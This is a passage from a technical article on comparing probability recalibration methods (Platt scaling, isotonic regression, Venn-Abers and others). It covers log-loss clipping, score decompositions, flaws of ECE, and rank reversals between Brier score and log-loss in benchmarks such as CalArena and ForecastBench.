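Many researchers never choose ε because their software does it for them. The documentation for *log_loss*, a function in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, states that the function clips predictions to [ε, 1 − ε], where ε is the machine precision of the predictions' number format. According to an older page, *sklearn.metrics.log_loss*, the default was 10⁻¹⁵ until version 1.2. Users could once set ε themselves, but the developers have removed that option. In a code review on GitHub, one developer argued for no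 clipping ("who are we to judge and MODIFY uncalibrated predicted probabilities!"), but most preferred a limit that depends on the number format.

The same predictions can therefore get different scores depending on how someone saved them. The code on GitHub accepts three formats:

| Format | ε | Loss for one false zero | A's summed log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.0 | 36.0 |
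| 32-bit | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| 16-bit | 0.00098 | 6.9 | 7.2 |

B's total is still 9.95, so A ranks below B in the 64-bit and 32-bit formats and above it in the 16-bit format. Someone who converts a file to 16 bits to save space could reverse the ranking without noticing.

The default also hides the problem, because the function returns a finite number where the formula gives infinity. In a test set of 1,000 cases, one false zero in 64-bit format adds 0.036 to the average log-loss. That is twice the average improvement from the best method in the benchmark by Berta and colleagues, but it doesn't look alarming on its own. Researchers who want a different limit have to clip the predictions before calling the function.

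### What to report

A comparison that uses log-loss should state the value of ε, the number format and whether the clipping is part of the method or only of the scoring code. Some methods, such as Venn-Abers prediction, have built-in limits, and the comparison tests those limits along with the rest of the method. Any further clipping should follow the rule in the plan, with ε small enough that it rarely changes a value the method is meant to produce.

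It also helps to count, for each method, how many test predictions were exactly 0 or 1 and how many of those were wrong. These counts don't depend on ε and take one line of code to compute. For the example above, one could write: "Method A gave a probability of 0 to 300 cases, one of which happened. A has the lower log-loss for ε between 0.00005 and 0.02, and B has the lower log-loss for any smaller ε." Readers can then see that the log-loss ranking depends on a single case and decide how heavily to penalise it.

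## Running the comparison so that the score measures recalibration

Once the plan fixes the main score and the clipping rule, comparing recalibration methods takes five steps.

1. Freeze the model and save its probabilities, at full precision, for labelled cases it did not train on.
2. Divide those cases into a calibration set and a test set. Related cases, such as several visits by one patient, belong on the same side.
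3. Fit every method on the same calibration set, and choose its settings there too.
4. Pass the test predictions through each fitted function, and score the results on the same test cases with the same clipping rule.
5. Score the unchanged predictions as one more competitor. Without them, a ranking will name a best method even if every method made the predictions worse.

If labelled cases are scarce, the calibration predictions can come from the training data. This means training several copies of the model, each on all but one part of the data, and using each copy to predict the part left out. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement for the tabular data in the CalArena benchmark.

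Choosing the number of bins by test score is an easy way to break step 3, because it amounts to fitting the test set. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) used three sets of ImageNet photographs: 20,000 to fit Platt scaling, 5,000 to place the bins and 25,000 to measure the result. Unequal tuning can also distort a comparison. In CalArena, Berta and colleagues ran most methods with default settings but used cross-validation to decide when to stop fitting the tree-based ones. They call this an arguably unfair advantage, though the tree-based methods generally did worse anyway.

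### The two parts of a score

A raw score can't show that a model is well calibrated, because it adds calibration error to refinement error. Dimitriadis and colleagues calculated the two errors separately for the solar flare forecasts. Forecasts from the Royal Observatory of Belgium had a better Brier score than the Korean agency's (0.172 against 0.184), although their calibration error was twice as large (0.014 against 0.007). The Belgian forecasts scored better because they were better at distinguishing days with flares from days without.

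To see how the split works, group the test cases by predicted probability. If a group has prediction p and observed frequency f, its average Brier score is

(p − f)² + f(1 − f),

and its average log-loss is

[f ln(f/p) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − p))] + [−f ln f − (1 − f) ln(1 − f)].

These are the earlier formulas for expected scores, with the observed frequency in place of the true probability. Averaged over all cases, the first term is the calibration error, which is a mean squared gap for the Brier score and a mean Kullback-Leibler divergence for log-loss. The second term is the refinement error, which for log-loss is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the outcome that remains after seeing the prediction. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derives a decomposition of this kind for every strictly proper score, and notes that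 DeGroot and Fienberg had a similar result for two outcomes in 1982.

Suppose a model makes only three different predictions on 1,000 test cases:

| Prediction | Cases | Observed frequency | Brier: calibration | Brier: refinement | Log-loss: calibration | Log-loss: refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 10% | 0.0025 | 0.09 | 0.021 | 0.325 |
| 30% | 300 | 20% | 0.0100 | 0.16 | 0.026 | 0.500 |
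| 80% | 300 | 60% | 0.0400 | 0.24 | 0.105 | 0.673 |
| Average over cases | | 28% | 0.0160 | 0.156 | 0.047 | 0.482 |

The Brier score is 0.172 and the log-loss is 0.529. Calibration error makes up only about 9% of each score, even though the model assigns a probability of 80% to events that happen 60% of the time.

Real predictions seldom repeat like this. If every case has its own prediction, every group contains one case and every observed frequency is 0 or 1. The formulas then give a refinement error of zero, and the whole score is counted as calibration error. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid this by estimating the frequencies with isotonic regression on the test cases. The resulting parts add up exactly and are never negative. But fitting and scoring on the same cases tends to overstate calibration error. Berta, Braun and colleagues tested estimators of this kind on simulated datasets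 where the true error was known. When they measured error as the average absolute gap, most of the estimators were too high on 69% to 98% of the datasets.

### Why recalibration can't lower refinement error

A recalibration function gives every case in a group with the same prediction the same new probability, so it can merge groups but can't split them.

Remapping the predictions changes p but not f, so any one-to-one mapping leaves the refinement error unchanged. Platt scaling on log-odds with a positive slope is one such mapping. Another is 1 − p, which would ruin the calibration of a good model.

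Refinement error rises only when a function merges groups. In the example, suppose a function gives the same output to the cases at 5% and at 30%. These 700 cases include 100 events, a frequency of 14.3%. The overall refinement error rises from 0.156 to 0.1577 for the Brier score, and from 0.482 to 0.489 for log-loss. Merging cannot lower refinement error, because f(1 − f) and the entropy are both concave, so their value at an average frequency is never below the average of their values.

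Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give the exact cost of merging, which is the average divergence between the old frequencies and the merged one. For the Brier score that is

0.4 × (0.10 − 0.143)² + 0.3 × (0.20 − 0.143)² = 0.0017.

Merging groups does no harm if they have the same frequency. It can help on balance when the calibration set is small, because a larger group gives a steadier estimate. Histogram binning and isotonic regression both rely on this.

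A better model would remove some refinement error. In another example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, half the cases have a true probability of 90% and half have 10%, but the model predicts 50% for all of them. Its Brier score of 0.25 is all refinement error, and a model that predicted the true probabilities would score 0.09.

### Post-hoc improvement

*Post-hoc improvement* is the score before recalibration minus the score after it, on the same test cases. It equals the fall in calibration error minus the rise in refinement error. Since refinement error can't fall, a positive improvement must come from better calibration, apart from sampling noise. A single score can't isolate calibration in this way because it combines both errors.

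Here are four functions applied to the three-group example:

| Outputs for 5%, 30% and 80% | Brier score | Improvement | Log-loss | Improvement | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 30%, 80% (unchanged) | 0.1720 | 0 | 0.529 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 12%, 22%, 62% | 0.1564 | 0.0156 | 0.483 | 0.046 | 0.02 |
| 14.3%, 14.3%, 60% | 0.1577 | 0.0143 | 0.489 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 28%, 28%, 28% | 0.2016 | −0.0296 | 0.593 | −0.064 | 0 |

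On a single test set, ranking methods by improvement gives the same order as ranking them by score, because every method starts from the same predictions. Measuring the difference from the starting score means that zero indicates no change, and it makes results from easy and hard datasets easier to combine.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that the largest improvement recalibration can make to any proper score equals the calibration error. Here that is 0.016 for the Brier score and 0.047 for log-loss. A real method falls short of this maximum by the calibration error it leaves plus any refinement error it adds. In the *V-ECE* tests on yes/no predictions, the improvement in Brier score on held-out cases was a median of only 37% of the true squared calibration error. A small improvement can therefore mean that the model was already well calibrated,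 or that the method couldn't fit the model's errors.

### Why ECE should not choose the winner

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of |p − f|, and the last column of the table gives it for each function. The constant forecast and the function that merges two groups both get a perfect 0, while the function with the best Brier score and log-loss comes third. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, makes the same point about constant forecasts, and one of the methods it tested was second-best overall but among the worst by ECE.

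A forecaster who reports the true probabilities can get a worse ECE than one who always says 50%. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) consider events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. If each distinct prediction forms its own group, reporting the true probabilities gives an ECE of at least 1/3, because each group contains a single case, whose observed frequency is 0 or 1. Always saying 50% gives an ECE of about 0.013 on 1,000 cases. Hartline and colleagues construct a calibration measure that is lowest on average when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. But as the sample grows, this measure shrinks towards zero for any calibrated forecast, including a constant one, so it can't replace a score that rewards telling cases apart.

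In practice, people compute ECE by sorting predictions into bins, and the result depends on where the bins lie. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a forecaster who predicts 50% for two kinds of case, then slightly lowers one forecast and slightly raises the other. Suppose the first kind never happens, the second always does, and the new forecasts are 49.9% and 50.1%. The Brier score improves a little, from 0.250 to 0.249. With ten equally wide bins, ECE rises from 0 to 0.499, because the bin edge at 50% separates the two forecasts. With fifteen, both forecasts fall in the same bin and ECE stays at 0. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote a 2022 review's warning that the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results".

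Noise pushes the ECE estimate up. With 1,500 cases spread evenly over fifteen bins, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 0.03. If its predictions were all one percentage point off, the expected value would rise by only about 0.001. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) also found that the bias was worse for better-calibrated models in simulations, which makes measured improvements unreliable. Errors in opposite directions within a bin cancel, which pushes the estimate down. On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues measured a calibration error of around 0.02 after Platt scaling with fifteen bins, and at least twice that with finer ones. They used the root of the mean squared gap, but found the same pattern for ECE. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, note that no method can estimate ECE with guaranteed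 accuracy without assumptions about the data.

Binned ECE also favours methods that bin. Histogram binning outputs nearly the same bin frequencies that ECE compares predictions against, and ECE doesn't measure the refinement lost when different predictions are merged into one bin. In CalArena's main set of yes/no predictions, the method that reduced ECE the most on average had the worst average Brier score.

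*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) shows that the choice of calibration measure can change which method wins. On ImageNet, ordinary histogram binning reduced ECE from 0.067 to 0.015, while a version fitted separately for each class raised it to 0.083. When ECE was computed separately for each class, the per-class version did better, with 0.156 against 0.181. ECE is still useful for describing a gap in percentage points once the method has been chosen with a proper score.

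### How certain is the difference?

When two methods are scored on the same cases, they share most of the chance variation in their scores, because an unlikely event increases the loss of both. The comparison should therefore be paired, using the mean and standard error of the differences between the two methods' losses on each test case.

Suppose a method maps the three predictions in the example to 10%, 20% and 60%. It improves the Brier score by 0.016, with a paired standard error of 0.0037, so the improvement is more than four standard errors from zero. Treating the two averages as independent would give a standard error of 0.0108, which is too large to distinguish the same improvement from noise.

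This standard error treats the fitted functions as fixed. A different calibration set would produce different functions, so a claim about the methods in general requires repeating the split and refitting the functions each time.

For log-loss, sorting the per-case differences by size is also useful, because a few cases can account for most of the total. If method A's average log-loss is 0.010 higher than B's on 2,000 cases, the total difference is 20. If A gave a probability of one in a million to each of two events that happened, and B gave each 2%, those two cases account for 19.8 of the 20. The standard error is then about 0.007, and in about 13.5% of bootstrap samples (new test sets drawn at random from the old one, with replacement) neither case appears and the difference nearly disappears. The largest differences can account for more than 100% of the total if the remaining cases favour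 A.

A comparison across many datasets should resample whole datasets, because results on the same data tend to be correlated. CalArena's 832 main yes/no experiments share 104 datasets, eight to each. If the results on each dataset were perfectly correlated, a standard error that treated all 832 as independent would be too small by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Berta and colleagues avoid this by drawing whole datasets with replacement. For 13 experiments on images, they had only three datasets, so they resampled the experiments instead. Those intervals are informative about other models on the same images, but much less so about other kinds of image.

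### Averages and win rates

Two common ways to combine results across datasets are to average the post-hoc improvements and to compute each method's win rate. The win rate is the share of competing methods that a method beats on each experiment, averaged over experiments.

Suppose method A beats method B by 0.0001 on nine datasets and loses by 0.01 on the tenth. A wins on 90% of the datasets, but its average score is worse by about 0.0009. Someone who will use one method on many datasets probably cares more about the average. The win rate suits someone who wants to know which method is more likely to do better on the next dataset, regardless of the margin.

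Averaging across experiments gives more influence to those with a large initial loss, and one infinite log-loss makes the average useless. A win rate treats an infinite loss like any other failure to win, so the methods can still be ranked, but the ranking doesn't show how badly the method failed. Win rates also count negligible differences as wins. When Berta and colleagues ran three versions of temperature scaling on ImageNet, the Brier scores agreed to the fifth decimal place, but the win rates still differed. A win rate also depends on which other methods are included, so adding several weak variants of one method raises the win rate of every method that beats them.

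CalArena also reports Elo ratings and a Friedman test followed by pairwise Nemenyi tests. These use only wins or ranks, so they don't measure the size of the improvements either. A comparison should report average improvements and each method's worst result alongside win rates.

### When Brier and log-loss disagree

If different methods win on the two scores, the first step is to list each method's largest log-losses, with the original prediction, the recalibrated one, the outcome and the other method's loss. The second is to recompute log-loss for several values of ε. The last is to set aside every case to which any method gave exactly 0 or 1, and compare all the methods again on the rest.

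For example, suppose that for 200 of 2,000 test cases, A predicts a probability of 0 and B predicts 1%, and the event happens in one of those 200. On the other 1,800 cases, A does slightly better on both log-loss and the Brier score.

| Comparison | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, all cases | 0.1355 | 0.1364 | A |
| Log-loss, ε = 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.4313 | 0.4191 | B |
| Log-loss, ε = 10⁻⁴ | 0.4186 | 0.4191 | A |
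| Log-loss, without the 200 cases | 0.4600 | 0.4620 | A |

The disagreement comes from a single false zero, a case where A gave a probability of zero to something that happened. A probably has the better curve over most of the range, with a fault at the end that one of the alternatives to clipping might fix. The last row can't be used as A's result because it leaves out the cases where A was certain, including the one it got wrong.

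If B had still won the last comparison, the cause would be something broader than false certainty. Sorting the test cases into ranges by their original prediction, which is the same for every method, and adding up the loss differences within each range would show where each method does better. One may be more accurate below 5% and the other in the middle, as in the earlier example of a function that understated a 1% risk tenfold. More clipping won't resolve this disagreement, but Murphy curves can show which users it affects.

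## How rankings of calibration methods change in published benchmarks

The largest published comparison of recalibration methods is CalArena, which Berta and colleagues released in May 2026. It contains 1,791 experiments in seven groups. Each experiment uses one model's saved predictions on one dataset, split into a calibration set and a test set, so every method starts from the same probabilities.

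Three of the groups, with 1,159 experiments in total, have yes/no outcomes. TabRepo-binary, the 832 experiments from the first section, uses established models such as logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees on datasets stored as tables. TabArena-binary has 314 experiments with eleven newer models on 30 such datasets. Eight of these models are foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many other tables. The vision group has only 13 experiments: four models on breast ultrasound images, four on pneumonia images, and five that sort photographs into animals and machines.

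For the tables with yes/no outcomes, Berta and colleagues chose each model's settings by ROC-AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen event a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-event. ROC-AUC does not measure calibration, so choosing settings this way favours neither log-loss nor the Brier score.

Earlier sections described many of the nineteen methods, but not three of the best. Write L for the log-odds of the original prediction p. Quadratic scaling adds a squared term to Platt scaling on log-odds:

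ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = α + βL + γL².

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, explain where the squared term comes from. If the model's log-odds follow one normal distribution among events and another among non-events, the correct recalibration is quadratic in L. The squared term is zero only if the two distributions have the same variance. This term can also make the curve reverse direction. With α = 0, β = 1 and γ = −0.05, the curve peaks at L = 10, so a prediction above 99.995% is recalibrated to a lower value than a prediction of 99.995%.

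Beta calibration uses separate slopes for the two ends of the range:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = c + a ln p − b ln(1 − p).

The slope a matters most for predicted probabilities near 0, and b matters most near 1. If the two slopes are equal, the formula is the same as Platt scaling on log-odds. Spline calibration instead fits a smooth curve from predicted probability to observed frequency, with a penalty on how sharply the curve bends.

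CalArena also includes three boosted-tree classifiers (CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost), which take the original probability as their only input and learn to predict the outcome.

### The two rankings side by side

Berta and colleagues rank methods mainly by the Brier score, because log-loss can be infinite, but they print the average post-hoc improvement for both. Here are the ranks of twelve of the twenty entries:

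| Method | TabRepo: Brier | TabRepo: log-loss | TabArena: Brier | TabArena: log-loss | Vision: Brier | Vision: log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Beta calibration | 4 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 6 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Spline | 2 | 13 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 15 |
| CDF-spline | 7 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 15 | 14 |
| CatBoost | 8 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
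| Venn-Abers | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Centred isotonic regression | 5 | 19 | 6 | 19 | 13 | 20 |
| Isotonic regression | 12 | 20 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 18 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 13 | 10 | 14 | 13 | 16 | 7 |
| Histogram, equal counts | 20 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 19 |
| Unchanged predictions | 18 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 20 | 17 |

Quadratic scaling, beta calibration and Platt scaling on log-odds are the top three methods on TabArena under both the Brier score and log-loss. Each improves the average Brier score by 0.0025 and the average log-loss by about 0.014. In the vision group, Venn-Abers prediction ranks first on both scores.

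Across all twenty entries, the rank correlation between the rankings by Brier score and by log-loss is 0.75 on TabArena, 0.58 on the vision tasks and 0.47 on TabRepo. The two rankings are therefore quite similar for the newer tabular models in TabArena and only loosely related elsewhere.

### Reversals that exact zeros and ones can explain

Isotonic regression, its centred version and the two kinds of histogram binning often predict exactly 0 or 1. By log-loss, these four methods take the bottom four places on TabRepo and four of the bottom five in the other two groups, but their Brier ranks vary much more.

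If false certainty causes these falls, a method that works like isotonic regression but never predicts 0 or 1 should escape them. Venn-Abers prediction is such a method. The table gives the average improvements, where a minus sign means that the method made the score worse:

| Group | Isotonic: Brier | Venn-Abers: Brier | Isotonic: log-loss | Venn-Abers: log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabRepo | 0.0023 | 0.0028 | −0.162 | 0.016 |
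| TabArena | 0.0015 | 0.0016 | −0.029 | 0.013 |
| Vision | 0.030 | 0.035 | −0.234 | 1.152 |

The two methods have similar Brier scores in every group, and only isotonic regression makes log-loss worse. Vovk and colleagues found the same pattern in their census data. If the scoring code used scikit-learn's 64-bit limit, a prediction that gives the true outcome zero probability has a log-loss of 36. One such prediction in about 200 test cases would then account for the whole difference in log-loss on TabRepo.

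This is good indirect evidence, but Berta and colleagues did not test the explanation. They did not state a clipping limit for log-loss, count the false zeros or repeat the ranking with a different limit. Any of these would show how much isotonic regression's last place on TabRepo depends on the scoring code.

The comparison also qualifies one of the paper's main conclusions, that smooth recalibration functions beat functions with steps. The paper's example is centred isotonic regression, which improves the average Brier score on the tabular data more than ordinary isotonic regression does (0.0030 against 0.0023 on TabRepo, and 0.0021 against 0.0015 on TabArena). But smoothing does not improve log-loss. Both versions make it worse by 0.162 on TabRepo, presumably because some predicted probabilities are still zero. In the vision group, the centred version is worse on both scores.

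Similar drops occur in the groups with more than two classes, where isotonic regression fits a separate curve for each class. Centred isotonic regression falls from 5th by the Brier score to 17th by log-loss on the TabRepo datasets, from 7th to 18th on TabArena and from 9th to 16th on images.

### Reversals that need another explanation

Leaving out the four methods that often predict 0 or 1 raises the rank correlation between log-loss and the Brier score from 0.75 to 0.94 on TabArena, so those methods account for nearly all of the disagreement there. The correlation rises only from 0.47 to 0.51 on TabRepo and from 0.58 to 0.59 on the vision tasks, where most of the disagreement remains.

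Platt scaling on probabilities moves the other way in the vision group, from 16th by the Brier score to 7th by log-loss. Venn-Abers prediction lowers the average log-loss by 1.15, and log-loss can't be negative, so the original predictions must have averaged at least 1.15. Predicting 50% for every image would have scored 0.69, so these models must have made a fair number of extremely confident mistakes. This may explain Platt scaling's higher rank by log-loss, since any method that moves extreme predictions away from 0 and 1 will remove most of the loss.

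Platt scaling on probabilities automatically maps p = 0 and p = 1 to values strictly between 0 and 1. It achieves 95% of the log-loss improvement of Venn-Abers prediction, but only 31% of the Brier improvement. The Brier score penalizes extreme mistakes less heavily than log-loss does, so it depends more on how well the curve fits everywhere else.

Platt scaling on log-odds has the opposite problem and falls from 2nd to 10th. Log-odds are infinite when a probability is exactly 0 or 1, so according to *Structured Matrix Scaling*, the team's package stops the logarithm of a probability from going below about −90. Turning log-odds of −90 into a prediction of 1% takes a slope of about 0.05. With no intercept, that slope would also turn a prediction of 90% into 53%, so the fit has to compromise between repairing the extreme predictions and keeping the rest useful. Quadratic scaling uses the same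 log-odds and falls from 4th to 12th.

Berta and colleagues tested a related question. On image datasets with several classes, they fitted three methods to the models' raw outputs, before rounding could turn any probability into exactly 0 or 1, and compared the results with fits to the saved probabilities. Rounding had no measurable effect on the Brier score, the only metric they report for this test. But a few extra false certainties would barely change the Brier score, so the explanation for the log-loss ranks is still untested.

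On TabRepo, spline calibration falls from 2nd to 13th while LightGBM rises from 14th to 5th. False zeros don't obviously explain either change. The boosted trees may produce less extreme probabilities, since Berta and colleagues limited tree depth, stopped training early and combined five classifiers for each method, all of which should discourage extreme predictions. Nobody has checked whether this explains the difference.

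The choice of metric also affects the paper's conclusion that general-purpose classifiers are not competitive for recalibration without modification, which is based on the Brier score. By log-loss, CatBoost ranks 2nd on TabRepo, and the three tree methods rank 2nd to 4th on the vision tasks. Someone who had chosen log-loss in advance would probably have judged these classifiers more favorably.

CDF-spline's first place by log-loss on TabRepo calls for more caution. The method fits a curve to cumulative frequencies by least squares and uses the curve's slope as the prediction, but nothing in the formula keeps that slope between 0 and 1. For the vision tasks, Berta and colleagues report an average log-loss improvement of 0.84 for CDF-spline, with an interval of "nan" (not a number). At least one experiment may have had no valid log-loss, and the reported average may leave it out. It would be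 sensible to count any predictions outside [0,1] before relying on the method's first place.

### Wide intervals, averages and win rates

Many of the ranks depend on very small differences. On TabRepo, the methods ranked 5th to 8th by the Brier score have the same printed average improvement, 0.0030. Quadratic scaling ranks first with 0.0036, with a 95% interval of ±0.0039. On log-loss, the improvement is 0.018 for CDF-spline and 0.009 for spline calibration, with intervals of about ±0.03. Spline calibration's fall from 2nd to 13th could be noise.

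These intervals are for each method's own average, though. Paired intervals for the differences between methods could be much narrower, but Berta and colleagues don't report any for log-loss, so readers can't tell from their tables which of the smaller reversals are real.

On TabRepo, isotonic regression worsens log-loss by an average of 0.162, with an interval of ±0.167. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.87 across the 104 datasets, more than five times the average. Most of the deterioration probably comes from a minority of datasets with very bad results, and isotonic regression may do no harm on many others.

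CalArena reports win rates only for the Brier score, so they can't be compared with win rates under log-loss. On TabRepo, the best win rate is around 0.6, against about 0.5 for the unchanged predictions, so no method reliably improves on them. On TabArena, the top three methods all have win rates above 0.7.

In the vision group, Venn-Abers prediction has the best average Brier score but only the fourth-best win rate. Platt scaling on log-odds has the best win rate there, above 0.8. Quadratic scaling has the best win rate averaged over the three yes/no groups, followed by Platt scaling on log-odds and beta calibration. Of these three methods, only beta calibration is in the top eight by average log-loss in every group.

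### Isotonic regression with 21 classifiers

*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) tested five recalibration methods on the 30 binary classification datasets from TabArena, with a different set of 21 classifiers ranging from naive Bayes to foundation models. It used five-fold cross-validation, so each fifth of the data served once as the test set.

Venn-Abers prediction ranked first on both scores, improving the Brier score by 4.14% and log-loss by 14.17% on average. Beta calibration ranked second on both, with improvements of 3.91% and 13.7%. Isotonic regression improved the Brier score by 3.74% but made log-loss slightly worse. Platt scaling improved log-loss by 9.75% but ranked below isotonic regression on the Brier score. The fifth method, Pearsonify, made both scores worse.

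These figures are averages of percentage changes, which can misrepresent a typical run because log-loss can fall by at most 100% but can rise without limit. If log-loss falls by 10% in nine runs and rises from 0.05 to 0.5 in a tenth, the average change is an 81% rise. Isotonic regression could therefore have improved log-loss in most runs despite its slight average rise. Conversely, Platt scaling improved log-loss by 9.75% on average, but improved it in only 49.8% of runs. Beta calibration improved log-loss most often, in 67.1% of runs. Venn-Abers prediction improved it in 63.2% of runs but had fewer extreme failures.

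The comparison with uncalibrated models has a more serious problem, which is that the recalibrated models learned from fewer cases. Manokhin and Grønhaug trained each uncalibrated model on all the training data, but held back part of that data as a calibration set when they tested a recalibration method. They acknowledge that if log-loss rises after recalibration, the cause could be a poor recalibration function, a weaker model, or both. The smaller training set could also partly explain why, as they report, strong models such as CatBoost and TabICL seldom improved on log-loss after recalibration.

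CalArena avoids this confound by applying every method to the same saved predictions. The confound matters less in comparisons between recalibration methods, because all five reduced the data available for training. The reversal between isotonic regression and Platt scaling is therefore more trustworthy than either method's estimated gain over no recalibration. But Manokhin and Grønhaug ran no significance tests and didn't investigate why the two scores gave different results for isotonic regression.

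The rankings of the 21 classifiers differed much less between the two scores than the rankings of the calibration methods did. Before recalibration, TabICL had the best average rank on both scores, at 2.52 for log-loss and 2.99 for the Brier score, and CatBoost came second on both. One exception was the nearest-neighbours classifier, which predicts the fraction of similar training cases in which the event happened. It did relatively worse on log-loss, which Manokhin and Grønhaug attribute to serious mistakes such as giving the true outcome a probability of 0.

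### A gap that three mistakes could produce

*Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) shows the same reversal in a much smaller study. Sinaga and Nair generated 1,000 cases with ten random features between 0 and 1. The outcome was 1 whenever the first two features added up to more than 1, and the other eight were irrelevant. They trained a random forest on these cases and recalibrated it in 50 runs of cross-validation.

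| Predictions | Average Brier score | Average log-loss | Spread of log-loss between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 0.0655 | 0.2626 | 0.014 |
| Platt scaling | 0.0296 | 0.1037 | 0.021 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0286 | 0.1131 | 0.060 |

Isotonic regression has the best Brier score, and Platt scaling has the best log-loss. Both are far better than the uncalibrated forest. The difference in Brier score narrowly passes the study's significance test, but the test treats the 50 runs as independent even though they reuse the same 1,000 cases.

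Sinaga and Nair suggest that isotonic regression is occasionally unstable for extreme predictions. They didn't test this, but arithmetic supports it. The 50 runs contain 10,000 test predictions, so the log-loss gap of 0.0094 per prediction adds up to 94. Under scikit-learn's 64-bit limit on the loss from a single prediction, three wrong predictions made with complete certainty would add 108. If they occurred in different runs, they would also increase the spread between runs to roughly 0.05, not far from the 0.060 in the table.

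This example is slightly unusual because every true probability is exactly 0 or 1, and a forecast of 0 is correct for half the cases. Isotonic regression can still do worse on log-loss because the forest sometimes puts a case in the wrong half.

### A simulation with a million test cases

Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, studied models of rare events. To balance the training data, researchers often keep every event and discard most of the non-events, which makes the model's predictions far too high. If they keep a fraction π₀ of the non-events, the correct adjustment adds ln π₀ to the log-odds. With π₀ = 0.02125, a prediction of 50% should become 2.1%. Platt scaling can make this correction exactly only if it is applied to log-odds rather than probabilities.

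Phelps and colleagues simulated 24 settings, one for each combination of four kinds of error in the original model, three event rates and two calibration set sizes. In each setting, they compared isotonic regression, the exact adjustment above and four versions of Platt scaling on a million test cases. Before computing log-loss, they replaced predictions of exactly 0 and 1 with 0.00001 and 0.99999.

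With that limit, the two scores almost always ranked the methods in the same order, apart from ties. At the printed precision, the rankings conflict in only three settings, and in all three isotonic regression does better on the Brier score than on log-loss. In one, it has a Brier score of 0.09276 against 0.09280 for Platt scaling on probabilities, but its total log-loss is 322,035 against 322,032. That gap of 3 is smaller than the 11.5 that a single false zero adds at that limit, so one mistake could have decided the order.

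All three reversals occurred with an event rate of 11% and a calibration set of 100,000 cases. With a calibration set of a million, they disappeared, and isotonic regression beat Platt scaling on probabilities by both log-loss and the Brier score. False certainty would explain this, since a larger calibration set leaves fewer test cases beyond its extremes. But more data also improves isotonic regression in the middle of the range, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Varying the clipping limit would have separated the two effects, but Phelps and colleagues didn't do this.

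Phelps and colleagues knew the true probabilities in their simulation, an advantage over benchmarks on real data. At an event rate of 0.22%, one set of adjusted predictions had a typical error of 0.145 percentage points, about two thirds of the event rate. Its Brier score was 0.00213, the same to five decimal places as those of much more accurate methods, but its total log-loss was 14,851, against 14,630 for Platt scaling on log-odds. Phelps and colleagues warn that small differences in either score can reflect large differences in the accuracy of the probabilities. For events this rare, readers would need more decimal places than the paper prints to compare methods by Brier score.

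## Recalibrating the forecasts of language models and people

ForecastBench is a public benchmark that compares language models with people on yes/no questions about future events. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and it generates the other half from data series, for example by asking whether a share price will be higher in 30 days. Epoch AI points out that the models can't have seen the answers in training, because nobody knows them when the models make their forecasts. The human standard is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

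### The Brier Index

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, used to rank forecasters by Brier score. In March 2026 it switched to the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

One criticism of the Brier score is that it is hard to interpret because its units are squared probabilities. An index converts the score to a scale on which perfect foresight scores 100% and always saying 50% scores 50%. The superforecasters' Brier score of 0.086 became an index of 70.6%, and the best models' 0.103 became 67.9%. Someone who gives 70.6% to every event that happens and 29.4% to every event that doesn't would have an index of 70.6%. The index is not the percentage of forecasts that were right.

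Taking the square root of an average Brier score doesn't change the ranking of forecasters. ForecastBench averages the Brier scores for its two kinds of question and then takes the root. Averaging the two indices instead can reverse a ranking. Suppose one forecaster has Brier scores of 0.04 on market questions and 0.16 on data questions, and another has scores of 0.01 and 0.2025, respectively. The first has the better average Brier score (0.100 against 0.106), but the second has the better average index (72.5% against 70%).

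The index is not strictly proper, although Kučinskas and colleagues say it is because it always rises when the Brier score falls. On a single question, the index is 100% minus the absolute error, which rewards exaggeration. The problem fades as the number of questions grows. With 100 questions and an average Brier score of about 0.1, the best report for an event with a 70% chance is roughly 70.4%. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, also notes that the index is not strictly proper but approaches propriety in large samples.

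### Why the projected date moved

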